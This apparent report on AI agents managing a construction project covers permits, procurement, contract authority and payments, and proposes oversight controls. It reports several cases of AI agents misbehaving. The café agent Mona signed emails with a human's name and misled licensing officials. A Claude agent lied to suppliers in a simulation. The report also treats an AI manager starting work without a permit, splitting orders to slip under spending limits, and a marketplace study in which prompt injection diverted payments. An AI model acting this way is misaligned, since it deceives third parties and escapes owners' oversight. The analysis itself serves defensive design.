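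The second message is more worrying than the first, but it has at least two possible explanations. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona's odd orders were probably due to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once old orders fell outside the window, Mona could no longer take them into account. The promise may have been lost the same way, though Petersson was talking about grocery orders. Or Mona may still have had the instruction available and written the email anyway, because a human name seemed likely to get results.

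Andon Labs could repeat the rule in every prompt in case the AI forgot it, but that might not help if the AI disregarded it. The company would then need an email system that prevents the AI from writing as anyone else. That system would also work if the AI forgot the rule, so an owner can install it without knowing which explanation is right.

The false names also hid that Mona had much of the influence over the café, which the officials had reason to ask about. Under Swedish alcohol law, licensing authorities look beyond the company itself and consider whether the people with significant influence over the business are suitable to run it.

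Willison objects to the experiment because it takes the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officer who reviewed the sketch. He thinks human operators should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects others. This seems right for permit applications. A person reading Mona's emails before they went out would surely have noticed a colleague's name at the bottom, but might not have realized the sketch was invented unless they knew the street.

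One café is weak evidence, and the agent has changed since. By June, Nextgov/FCW found it running on GPT-5.5, with 18,486 kronor left of its original 300,000. The café was still open in November, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Other models may handle officials better, but Mona wasn't the only agent to be dishonest to get results. Brooks mentions an earlier Andon Labs simulation in which Anthropic's Claude, running a vending-machine business, lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal.

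### What a permit officer can stop

The police acted as a small outside check on Mona. They didn't work for Andon Labs, and they reviewed Mona's first submission and refused it. A building department would review a data center much more carefully, and its inspectors would also visit the site. Those visits are probably the strongest part of the check, because an inspector can see that steel is missing even if an AI controls every document.

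But officials check the building, so an AI manager could gain far too much control over a project even if the building meets every code. Plan checkers don't ask who holds the bank login or whether the director reads what he signs. The police could judge Mona's sketch without knowing who ran the café. Only the alcohol officials had a reason to ask who did, and Mona misled them about who was writing.

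The county also can't tell who is using the director's login for its permit portal. If he gives it to the AI, the AI can act as him there. So the owner should keep such logins with the people they belong to, even when that slows the project down.

### When waiting costs more than the fine

Permit delays can tempt an AI to start work without approval, because the early start may be worth more than the penalty. Suppose each month of earlier opening is worth $5 million to the owner, and the AI could save two months by starting the foundations before the permit arrives. If the only penalty is a $500,000 fine, the early start gains $9.5 million even if the county is certain to find out. Now suppose there is no fine, but a 60 percent chance that the county stops work for four months. The expected loss is $12 million against a gain of $10 million, so it's better to wait. This is another example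 of Carlsmith's option control, but here the county sets the odds instead of the owner.

Those sums leave out the lawful ways to save time, as well as any reluctance to break the law, which an owner would hope the AI has. A design with 99 megawatts of generators still lets the owner seek the energy commission's exemption, and an AI that finds such a design has done its job well. Presenting one data center as two smaller projects to make its effects look minor would be unlawful, because California law requires the county to review the project as a whole. An instruction to take the fastest lawful route would rule out the second plan, but many cases are less clear, and the AI would have to decide whether they are lawful.

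Data-center builders face this pressure most when securing power. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centers, so even an application written well by an AI could not get through. To discourage speculative requests, a 2025 state law had already required very large users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control a site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Such fees will matter more if an AI can write fifty requests in an afternoon. A project held up by a pause can wait, move to another state, or generate its own electricity.

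xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center in Memphis in 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted, and ran gas turbines on the site without air permits. The county health department accepted that temporary turbines were exempt. Environmental lawyers disagreed, and in 2025 they published aerial images showing as many as 35 turbines. That July the county granted a permit for 15, which opponents appealed. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a new rule that portable turbines of this kind also need air permits. By then xAI had installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the dispute had spread there. Mississippi regulators approved 41 turbines at Southaven in March.

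People made the decisions in both Texas and Memphis, so neither case is evidence of how an AI manager behaves. The Memphis case does show how attractive it can be to build first and argue about the permit later, especially when the local authority accepts a generous reading of the rules. An AI that learned from past projects which shortcuts had worked could easily learn this one.

It's less certain that permits are the delay an AI would try hardest to avoid. Mona cut corners with an electricity supplier as well as with licensing officials, and nobody has compared how an AI behaves when seeking permits with how it behaves elsewhere on a project. Permits do differ from most other delays in that a manager can't lawfully buy the approval itself. A manager can often pay a manufacturer extra to deliver a transformer sooner, and some building departments sell a faster review, but once lawful spending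 stops helping, the manager can only wait, change the project or cheat.

An AI would still need other people's help to cheat on a construction site. Other firms have to deliver the turbines, connect them to the gas line and switch them on. If the owner's contracts require those firms to get a copy of the permit directly from the agency before they start, the AI's word that it has one won't be enough.

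## Choosing suppliers and signing contracts

Buying equipment involves far fewer formalities than buying land or getting a permit. Nobody has to notarize an order for a transformer or swear to its contents, and an exchange of emails can be enough to make it binding. An AI manager could therefore run most of the purchase itself. It might also commit the owner to millions of dollars without the bank login or formal authority to sign.

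### Buying one transformer

The AI would need the finance director's approval to buy the $3 million transformer, because it may spend only $2 million on its own. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so the AI would start this purchase before most of the drawings exist.

| Step | What the AI can recommend | What it could commit the owner to | What the owner can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
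| Specification | Power rating, voltage, noise, energy losses, delivery date | Nothing yet | Everything, though late changes cost time |
| Invitation to bid | Which makers to invite, the deadline, how to score the bids | Usually only the announced procedure, which binds public owners more than private ones | A private owner can normally reject every bid |
| Comparison | A ranking, with reasons | Nothing | The whole ranking |
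| Negotiation | Price, payment dates, warranty, compensation for late delivery | Any term it accepts in writing, and possibly the whole contract | Offers that the maker hasn't accepted yet |
| Award | The winner and the wording of the order | The full price | Only what the contract or the maker allows, usually for a fee |
| Deposit | When to pay, and what security to ask for | The deposit, if the owner cancels or the maker goes bankrupt | Some or all of it, if a bank has guaranteed a refund |
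| Delivery | Whether to accept the unit after testing | Acceptance, which makes it harder to send the unit back | A faulty unit, if the owner objects promptly |

The owner can back out cheaply until the contract is awarded, but the AI can influence who wins it long before then. If the specification requires a tank that only one factory makes, no other maker can win. An engineer who doesn't depend on the AI could catch this by asking the other makers which requirements ruled them out.

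The comparison also leaves room for judgment, because the purchase price is only part of a transformer's cost. Suppose maker A asks $3 million and maker B asks $2.7 million, but B's unit wastes enough extra electricity to cost the owner another $500,000 over its life. A is then $200,000 cheaper overall. But if B promises delivery a week sooner, and each month of earlier opening is worth $5 million, that week is worth about $1.15 million, which makes B about $950,000 better overall. The choice then depends on the AI's estimate of whether B will deliver on time. If the director sees only the final ranking, she won't know that one estimate decided it. She could ask the AI which assumptions would change the ranking if they were wrong.

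An AI can bargain with every manufacturer at once and keep track of each concession. It might also lie, as Claude did to its suppliers in the simulated vending business. A manufacturer that cut its price because of a rival bid the AI invented may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages from the owner.

Canceling an order costs more as manufacturing progresses. The contract for a $3 million order might let the owner cancel for $300,000 in the first month, $1.2 million once the manufacturer has bought the steel and copper, and the full price once assembly starts. An owner who reviews the AI's orders only once a quarter could discover a mistake when canceling already costs $1.2 million.

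### How software can bind a company

A company acts through people, so the law has rules about whose actions bind it. An employee has actual authority if the company has told her, directly or by implication, that she may act for it. She has apparent authority if the company's own conduct gives outsiders good reason to think she may. A purchasing manager with a company email address and a long history of orders can therefore bind her employer to a purchase her boss had forbidden, unless the seller knew or should have known about the ban.

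The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program can't legally be an agent. This is little help to an owner who wants to escape a contract, because if the AI is only an instrument, its messages are the owner's messages.

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under Minnesota's version of the section, *Automated Transactions*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person, for example when an AI manager deals with a manufacturer's sales director. The human intention behind the contract comes from programming the machine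 and using it. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

The act gives more protection against a person's mistake than against an AI's. Suppose the sales director types an extra zero into an order form that the AI runs, and the form gives him no chance to correct it. He may be able to cancel if he reports the error promptly and hasn't benefited from it. If the AI adds the zero, the owner has to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps when the other side didn't know about the error.

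In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law for contracts that software forms or carries out. It deals more directly with AI, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Where enacted, it prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an AI's actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

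The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the data center, the answer to all three would probably be the project company. The company might still have a claim against the firm that supplied the AI, but that wouldn't release it from the transformer order.

### An order above the limit

Suppose the AI emails maker B and accepts its $2.7 million offer without asking the finance director. The AI has no actual authority to do so. But the owner has told B to deal with that email address and has paid for three smaller orders sent from it, and nobody has told B about the $2 million limit. B has a good case that the owner must pay, because B relied on the owner's conduct and couldn't see the owner's internal rules.

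UNCITRAL's optional article 8 would probably lead to the same result. It stops a supplier from relying on an AI's action if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The owner would have trouble meeting either condition, because it isn't surprising that an AI hired to buy equipment buys a transformer, and B had no reason to suspect a problem. An order for 300 transformers would be different, since B ought to wonder why one data center needs so many.

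An abnormal price may not be enough to cancel a deal. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform, Quoine. Quoine had reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. The judges looked at what the programmer on the winning side knew when he wrote the software, and found that he hadn't known about any mistake. That software followed fixed rules, and it's harder to say what a programmer knew about the future behavior of a language model.

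The owner's best protection is to tell suppliers about the limit. The invitation to bid can state that no order above $2 million is valid until the finance director signs it, and give a phone number that suppliers can call to check. B could then hardly claim that it believed the AI's email was enough. The notice should come directly from the owner, because an AI that writes all the invitations could leave it out. Lawyers are also developing standard wording for contracts of this kind. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it as of May.

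The owner then has to follow its own rule. If the director lets two orders above the limit go through because they were good deals, the next maker can argue that the limit wasn't real. If she learns of an unauthorized order and pays the deposit anyway, she has probably approved it. Under American sales law, a business that receives a written confirmation of a deal generally has ten days to object before it loses the defense that it never signed anything. If the confirmation goes only to the AI's inbox, those ten days can pass without any person knowing about the order. Sending the director a copy would prevent this with almost no effort.

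### Splitting a purchase

A spending limit can fail even if every order is within it. Suppose the director prefers maker A's transformer, which costs $3 million: $1.7 million for the main unit, $800,000 for cooling equipment and controls, and $500,000 for transport and assembly. If the AI orders these three items separately, each order is below the $2 million limit and doesn't need the director's approval, but the owner still owes the full $3 million.

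The AI may have an innocent reason. A's quotation may list three items, or the AI may have noticed that small orders go through in an hour while large ones wait a week. An auditor who sees only the orders can't tell whether the AI was trying to evade anything.

A stricter limit helps, but its effect depends heavily on what counts toward it. The table shows four ways to apply the same $2 million limit. The AI could also buy the cooling equipment and the transport from other firms, or sign a $150,000 reservation that becomes a $3 million order after 30 days unless the owner cancels.

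| What the $2 million limit covers | Three orders from A | Orders from three firms | $150,000 reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | Allows all three | Allows all three | Allows it |
| Each supplier over 90 days | Stops the second order | Allows all three | Allows it |
| The installed transformer, by the price on each order | Stops the second order | Stops the second order | Allows it |
| The installed transformer, by the most the owner could owe | Stops the second order | Stops the second order | Stops it |

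The last rule works best in theory, but someone other than the AI has to decide which orders count as part of the transformer purchase. Otherwise the AI could record the transport as general site logistics. Even then, the limit stops the AI only after it has ordered the $1.7 million main unit. The director can refuse the second order, but the owner would be left with a main unit that is useless without cooling. The director has more choice if the AI must give the total cost of a working installation before it orders any part.

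An approved-supplier list can help keep the AI from buying from an unreliable or fake company, but only if the AI can't add names to it. Mona, the café agent, chose suppliers that didn't ask for an electronic identity, and an AI under time pressure could similarly recommend firms with loose procedures. A short list can also exclude a new manufacturer with a better price.

Companies commonly separate choosing a supplier from paying it. The system that picks a transformer maker shouldn't be able to change the maker's bank details or release the deposit. This guards against a common fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and announces a new bank account, but it doesn't stop an AI from committing the owner to a contract. If the AI has already accepted a binding offer and the finance department refuses to pay the deposit, the owner is in breach. Owners therefore need to control who can accept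 an offer, even if the AI has no access to the bank account.

### AI buyers in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at Microsoft, is the most detailed experiment on AI buying agents. It simulated one market for restaurants and another for contractors, whose listings included features such as background-checked crews. AI agents shopped on behalf of customers, and other agents sold on behalf of businesses. A buying agent could search a directory, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had 33 customers and 99 businesses.

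Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the average price was $1,000, a customer who paid $900 gained $1,100 when every requirement was met, but lost the $900 when the job came without the required crew.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Agents that had to find businesses themselves did worse, although the leading commercial models still did better than buying from the cheapest business without checking its features.

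Customers often gained less when searches returned more businesses. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

All the models also favored the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the advantage was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 bought from contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

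The team then let some sellers cheat. These sellers added fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors to their listings, or used prompt injection, which means hiding text in a document so that an AI treats it as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating seller.

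These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at waiting and comparing. The simulated contractors sold standard services at listed prices, which is closer to home repair than to building a data center. Each purchase took place in a new market, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The agents had no competing interests in the simulation, so the customers' losses came from the agents' mistakes. The experiment can't show whether an AI manager would favor a supplier for reasons of its own.

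The preference for the first offer should be fairly easy to remove from a formal tender. The owner can hold all the bids until the deadline and then give them to the AI together, in random order. The preference is a bigger problem in the many small orders that builders place by phone and email, such as a crane for two days or a load of gravel, because an AI might favor the firm whose sales software replies fastest.

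Prompt injection is a concern in any tender, because a bidder could easily hide instructions to the AI in a 300-page bid. A separate program could copy the prices and dates into a fixed form, so that the AI comparing the bids never reads the bids themselves. The AI might then miss a useful warning elsewhere in a bid, so someone should still read the winning bid in full before the award. Calling the issuer is still the simplest way to find out whether a certificate is fake.

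The sellers' software may raise prices without cheating. In a study that Bansal and colleagues cite, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level the prices settled. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. The economists found similar behavior in simulated auctions.

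The few companies that make electrical transformers bid against each other repeatedly, so AI pricing agents could plausibly push up bids in this market. If the companies all used similar agents, every bid might be high without any agreement for prosecutors to find. The owner's AI would then pick the cheapest of several inflated bids and report that it had found the best price. An independent cost estimate could reveal the problem. Public bodies that publish losing bids may make it worse, because the agents can use those bids to learn how their competitors set prices.

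### Albania's AI minister

Albania announced a much bigger role for AI in public purchasing than any of these experiments tested. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, Diella was to assess every bid independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that the president had issued a decree allowing Rama to create a virtual ministry. But Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and Akin describes the appointment as symbolic.

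Diella's actual authority seems to have changed very little since then. In February 2026 it was still technically a chatbot, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). An IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

Rama later said that experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and that the country was ready to start building the procurement system. He described the plan in *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, a government transcript from the Media and Information Agency. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, take over drafting specifications and setting maximum budgets, evaluate offers and monitor contracts. Anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed manually.

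The head of the procurement agency told reporters in September 2026 that the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister has set autumn next year as the target for using AI in public procurement.

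By November the government was promising less independence for the AI. It presented a centralized purchasing model in which technology would support every step but people would make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella introduced the model in a video message. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original account, the process wouldn't be closed off on Diella's screen and people could check it by hand.

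So more than a year after the announcement, Diella apparently had a minister's title but no power to award a contract. An AI with no title would have more real authority over public tenders if it ranked the bids for a busy official.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, is under investigation for tender rigging. In December 2025, its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors allege both belonged to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Prosecutors also allege that members of the group used threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals.

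IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) draws on an investigation by a network of journalists and adds an allegation that officials took kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone, and the investigation was continuing. The contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing.

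If the allegations are true, an AI that scored the bids fairly would still have missed much of the scheme. A company that withdraws an appeal because of a threat can look the same in the records as one that changed its mind. The people running the AI could also influence the result by choosing which records it receives. Albania's main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

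A private owner faces a smaller version of the same problem. Someone at the firm that supplies the AI manager might be able to change how it scores transformer bids, and the owner's finance director would see only a new ranking. She could reduce that risk by settling the scoring rules before the bids arrive and keeping her own copy, so that another person can recalculate the result.

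## Supervising contractors, approving changes and paying bills

Once the owner has signed the contracts, the contractors start building. They ask what to do when two drawings conflict or when they find something unexpected in the ground, and they send a bill every month. Somebody has to respond for the owner. An AI manager could do this, because nearly all the responses are written messages. Many of these messages commit the owner to paying money. For example, telling a contractor to build something differently can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost of the data center.

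### What the Engineer and the Project Manager may do

Two families of standard contracts describe the manager's powers in detail. The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) publishes one, which is common on international projects. Under FIDIC contracts, an "Engineer" runs the contract for the owner. Under the other family, the British NEC4, a "Project Manager" does this.

| Lever | FIDIC Engineer (2017 Red and Yellow Books) | NEC4 Project Manager |
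|---|---|---|
| Contractor's questions | Clarifies unclear documents | Decides how to resolve inconsistent documents |
| Instructions | Can order whatever the work requires | Can change the work or stop it |
| Changes | Orders "variations" | Settles the price of changes, and of other events at the owner's risk, as "compensation events" |
| Quality | Inspects, tests and rejects work | Accepts or rejects designs; a separate Supervisor checks the work |
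| Extra time | Decides if the parties can't agree | Decides together with the price |
| Payment | Certifies the amount, with reasons for withholding any of it | Certifies the amount within a week of each assessment date |
| Termination | Can order the contractor to correct a failure, which may lead the owner to terminate | Checks that the reason is valid, then issues the certificate |

GMH Planning's *Role of the Project Manager*, a briefing for British contractors, counts more than 700 references to the Project Manager in NEC4's main construction contract. The contractor has to obey the manager's instructions unless they are illegal, impossible or outside its competence. *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, says that under FIDIC the contractor can also refuse an instruction that is unsafe or that changes the work without being identified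 as a change. A contractor who suspects such a change must object before starting the work, and the instruction lapses if the Engineer doesn't answer within seven days.

An AI could easily order changes by accident when it answers a contractor's questions. Suppose the drawings show a door 2.4 meters wide, but the equipment list includes a cooling unit that needs 2.7 meters. The contractor asks which is right, and the AI replies "2.7". Under NEC4 that answer counts as a change to the work, and because the owner supplied the inconsistent documents, the inconsistency is read in the contractor's favor when the change is priced. An AI that answers 40 questions a day could issue many change orders before anyone notices. The owner can require the AI to state in every answer whether it affects the price or the schedule, and have a person review the answers that do.

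### Powers the owner can hold back

FIDIC lets the owner list powers that the Engineer may use only with the owner's consent. Under the World Bank's (2025) standard contract for works it finances, the Engineer needs written consent to order a variation, except in an emergency or when the extra cost is below a stated percentage of the contract price. This rule resembles the spending limit an owner might set for an AI, but the Engineer decides what counts as an emergency. An owner using an AI could limit the emergency exception to danger to life or property, and require the AI to phone a person at the same time.

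Such a limit may not protect the owner from the contractor's bill. According to FIDIC training slides (2023), the contract treats the owner's consent as given whenever the Engineer uses the power, so the contractor can build what the Engineer ordered and charge for it even if the owner never agreed. Hong Kong's versions of NEC seem to work differently. Under those, according to Pinsent Masons' *Hong Kong SAR NEC forms hold limits to instructing changes*, a contractor may be able to refuse an instruction that exceeds the Project Manager's authority and claim for a breach by the owner. The contractor therefore has a reason to check the limit before starting work.

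An owner can also use software to withhold powers from the AI. CECA's *Instructions from Project Managers and associated delegation of powers* (2021) explains that under NEC4, only the named Project Manager can change the scope of the work unless they have formally delegated that power. If the contract names a communication system, instructions must go through it. Such systems can control who may raise or accept each message (Hide, *5 Myths Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, 2023). Oracle's *User Guide for NEC4 Project Manager* (2026) covers submitting instructions and notifying compensation events through Oracle's software. An owner could let the AI write drafts in such software but let only a person send them. As with the permit portal, this works only if the Project Manager doesn't share their login with the AI.

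The owner can't reserve every decision for itself. When the parties to a FIDIC contract can't settle a claim for money or time, the Engineer makes a formal decision, called a determination. Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books* points out that the Engineer doesn't need the owner's consent for this, since otherwise the owner would be judging a claim against itself.

Ending a contractor's work is mostly up to the owner and the contractor. Under NEC4, the one that wants to terminate starts by notifying the other and the Project Manager, according to CECA's *Termination* (2025). But NEC, the contract's publisher, says the Project Manager has to agree that the reason complies with the contract before issuing the termination certificate. An AI with that job could delay an owner's attempt to dismiss a contractor, even though it works for the owner. This might be useful, because terminating without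 a valid reason can be very expensive.

### Where the contracts expect a person

FIDIC's Engineer can be a firm, but the firm must appoint a natural person to act for it. That person must be a suitably qualified professional engineer and fluent in the contract's language. An AI can't meet the professional qualification requirement. The World Bank's amendments replace "he/she" with "it", which could cover an AI, but they also require the Engineer's staff to include qualified engineers.

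NEC4 is less strict. *ECC Clause 14 Project Manager and Supervisor* (Hide, 2024) describes the Project Manager as the person named in the contract data. An owner can name a human and have the AI work for her, which avoids a court dispute over whether software counts as a person under the contract.

She would still have to use her own judgment. NEC traces this duty to a 1974 case about an architect's certificates. Lord Reid said in that case that architects must often follow their client's instructions, but in matters that call for professional skill they must form their own opinion and apply the contract fairly to both sides. In 2005 an English court applied the same principle to NEC's Project Manager. If she signs a certificate that the AI drafted and can't explain the figure, it's doubtful that she has formed her own opinion.

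The same article suggests that a Project Manager needs to be only 51 percent certain of a decision. An AI's rating of "51 percent" for a claim means little unless about half of the claims it rates that way turn out to be valid.

An AI told to keep the project under budget would also have a reason to undervalue the contractor's claims. People face the same pressure. BCLP's *FIDIC Contracts* (2026) reports that contractors at FIDIC's December 2025 conference doubted whether an Engineer paid by the owner could be neutral. An owner could separate the jobs of protecting the budget and assessing claims more cheaply with AI than with people. One copy, given the budget, could argue the owner's side, while another assessed the claim from the contract, the site records and both sides' arguments. Two copies of the same model may share blind spots, though, and the contractor would probably want to see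 the second copy's instructions.

Telling contractors about the AI before they bid would also help. Mackay explains in *Can a client be a Project Manager?* that an owner may name its own employee as Project Manager at the start, because the contractor then knows about it and implicitly agrees. Appointing one halfway through is more questionable, and an owner who quietly hands the assessments to an AI at that stage could face similar objections.

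### One change order, from the trench to the bank

On a Monday, an excavator uncovers a brick drain where the transformer's foundation should go. The drain isn't on any of the project's drawings, and water is running through it. The contractor stops digging there, sends photographs and asks what to do. Suppose the contract follows NEC4.

The AI first suggests moving the foundation eight meters, which would cost about $90,000. The engineer who sealed the drawings refuses because the transformer would then stand in the fire lane, so the only option left is to reroute the drain.

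Someone also has to decide who pays. Under NEC4 the owner generally pays for ground conditions that an experienced contractor would have judged too unlikely to allow for. The AI can search old maps for the drain in minutes. If a 1931 map in the bid documents shows it, the contractor probably should have allowed for it. If the only copy was in an archive across town, two competent engineers could disagree, and the Project Manager has to use her judgment.

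She has a week to decide whether the drain counts as a compensation event. The contractor then has three weeks to quote a price, and she has two weeks to reply, so settling the price can take six weeks. If the whole project waited that long, the delay would cost the owner nearly $7 million, at $5 million a month. Managers therefore often order urgent work first and settle the price later, which NEC4 allows. A normal spending limit is little help then, because nobody knows the price yet. The owner could apply the limit to a cautious estimate from someone other than the AI.

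The contractor quotes $310,000 and three extra weeks. The Project Manager can accept the quotation, ask for a revised one or make her own assessment. Once she settles it, the contract price and completion date change. At the next assessment date she works out how much of the drain is finished and certifies that amount within a week. The owner normally pays within three weeks of the assessment date.

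What the AI can do at each stage depends on its powers:

| AI's powers | Contractor's question | Price | Payment | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only advises | Drafts an answer | Checks the quotation | Drafts the certificate | A person can refuse to send the draft |
| May instruct and certify | Orders the reroute on Monday | Accepts or reduces the quotation | Issues the certificate, and the finance department pays | The owner can cancel the work but must pay for what the contractor has done |
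| May also release money | Orders the reroute on Monday | Accepts or reduces the quotation | Certifies and pays | The owner has to recover money it has already paid |

Suppose the drain turns out to be abandoned and the water came from a leaking hydrant. The contractor could have plugged the drain for $20,000. If the AI only advises, the engineer can ask about the water before anyone orders the reroute, but if the AI can give instructions, the contractor may have bought $80,000 of pipe by Wednesday.

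An AI that also releases money could pay for the whole reroute when only half the pipe has been laid. NEC4 lets the Project Manager correct the error in a later certificate, which works if the owner still owes the contractor more than the overpayment. If the overpayment is on the last bill, or the contractor goes bankrupt, the owner may never recover the money.

An AI that only advises can cost the owner money too. Suppose the contractor quotes $310,000 and the AI recommends $240,000, but the Project Manager is on vacation and nobody replies. After two weeks, the contractor can give notice that the reply is late. If nobody replies within two weeks of that notice, the contract treats the quotation as accepted, and the owner pays $70,000 more than the AI recommended. FIDIC does the opposite for claims. If the Engineer misses the deadline for a determination, the claim is treated as rejected,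 and the contractor can take it to a dispute board. An owner who reserves these decisions for people should name a deputy to make them when the usual person is away.

### When the contractor disagrees

Under FIDIC, the Engineer's determination becomes binding unless one side objects within 28 days. An objection sends the dispute to a standing board, and arbitration can follow. Under NEC, a contractor can refer a dispute to an adjudicator. A contract clause quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives allows the adjudicator to revise anything the Project Manager did or failed to do. Under the usual British option, the adjudicator's decision becomes final unless a party objects within four weeks.

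NEC's *The importance of a valid notice of dissatisfaction after adjudication* describes a typical dispute. Kier's work on a bus interchange in Bolton ran late. The project manager withheld money as damages for the delay, so Kier asked an adjudicator for more time and the return of the money.

Disputes can wipe out an AI's savings. Suppose the AI values the $310,000 drain at $120,000 to protect the budget. An adjudicator later sets the price at $280,000 and charges $40,000 in fees, which the owner has to pay. The drain has now cost the owner $320,000, more than the original quotation, not counting either side's legal fees. NEC says a project manager who makes her own assessment may not strictly have to give reasons, but that giving them may help. An AI can easily write reasons, though the contractor will also want to see the measurements and rates behind the figure.

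Contractors have no reason to dispute an overpayment, so if the AI overvalues the drain at $400,000, the contractor will probably say nothing. The owner would have to find the mistake, perhaps by hiring a cost consultant to recheck a few accepted quotations each month. The consultant should choose which quotations to recheck, because the AI could leave out the doubtful ones.

An AI may soon also help judge these disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association's international division and McKinsey's AI unit unveiled an "AI arbitrator" based on 1,500 construction awards. According to BCLP, it handles low-value disputes between two parties under a human arbitrator's supervision, and it reportedly makes the process 25 percent faster and 30 percent cheaper. In a discussion at FIDIC's conference about whether AI should make decisions under FIDIC contracts, the most common answer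 was "not at any level, yet". The view that AI should be used at every stage, from the Engineer's determination to arbitration, was a close second.

### Who holds the money

As with supplier orders, keeping the bank login from an AI doesn't help much if the certificates it issues create debts. In a case reported by Judiciary NI (2025), a contract on NEC terms gave the owner's manager 14 days from the assessment date to certify a payment, which was due three weeks after that date. An owner who wanted to pay less had to give notice at least seven days before the final date for payment. If the final date was also three weeks after the assessment, a certificate issued on day 14 would have left the owner only that day to object. NEC4's usual one-week limit for certifying gives the owner at least another week. The AI should therefore send each certificate both to the contractor and to someone in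 the finance department who can object.

Owners commonly hold back part of each payment, called retention or retainage, until the contractor finishes or fixes the remaining defects. California has capped it at 5 percent on most private projects since January 2026. On a $40 million building contract, 5 percent comes to $2 million by the end. It gives the contractor a reason to come back and finish, and the owner may be able to recover a mistaken payment from it. The owner loses both benefits once the retention is released, so an AI that pays the monthly bills shouldn't also decide when to release it.

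American subcontractors and suppliers who aren't paid don't have to rely on the manager. They can usually record a mechanic's lien, a claim against the property they improved. In California they must give certain notices before recording the lien and sue within a short time afterward, but the court can eventually order a sale of the property. The lien also makes it harder for the owner to sell the data center or borrow against it.

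An owner can face a lien even after paying the main contractor in full. Suppose $180,000 of the drain's price is for a drainage firm, and the main contractor receives the money but doesn't pass it on. The firm can record a lien, and the owner may have to pay the $180,000 twice. Owners protect themselves by collecting lien waivers, documents in which each firm gives up its lien rights for the work that a payment covers. An AI would be good at matching hundreds of waivers to invoices, but it might miss a firm that worked on the site and isn't on any list, so somebody should compare the waivers with the foreman's daily log.

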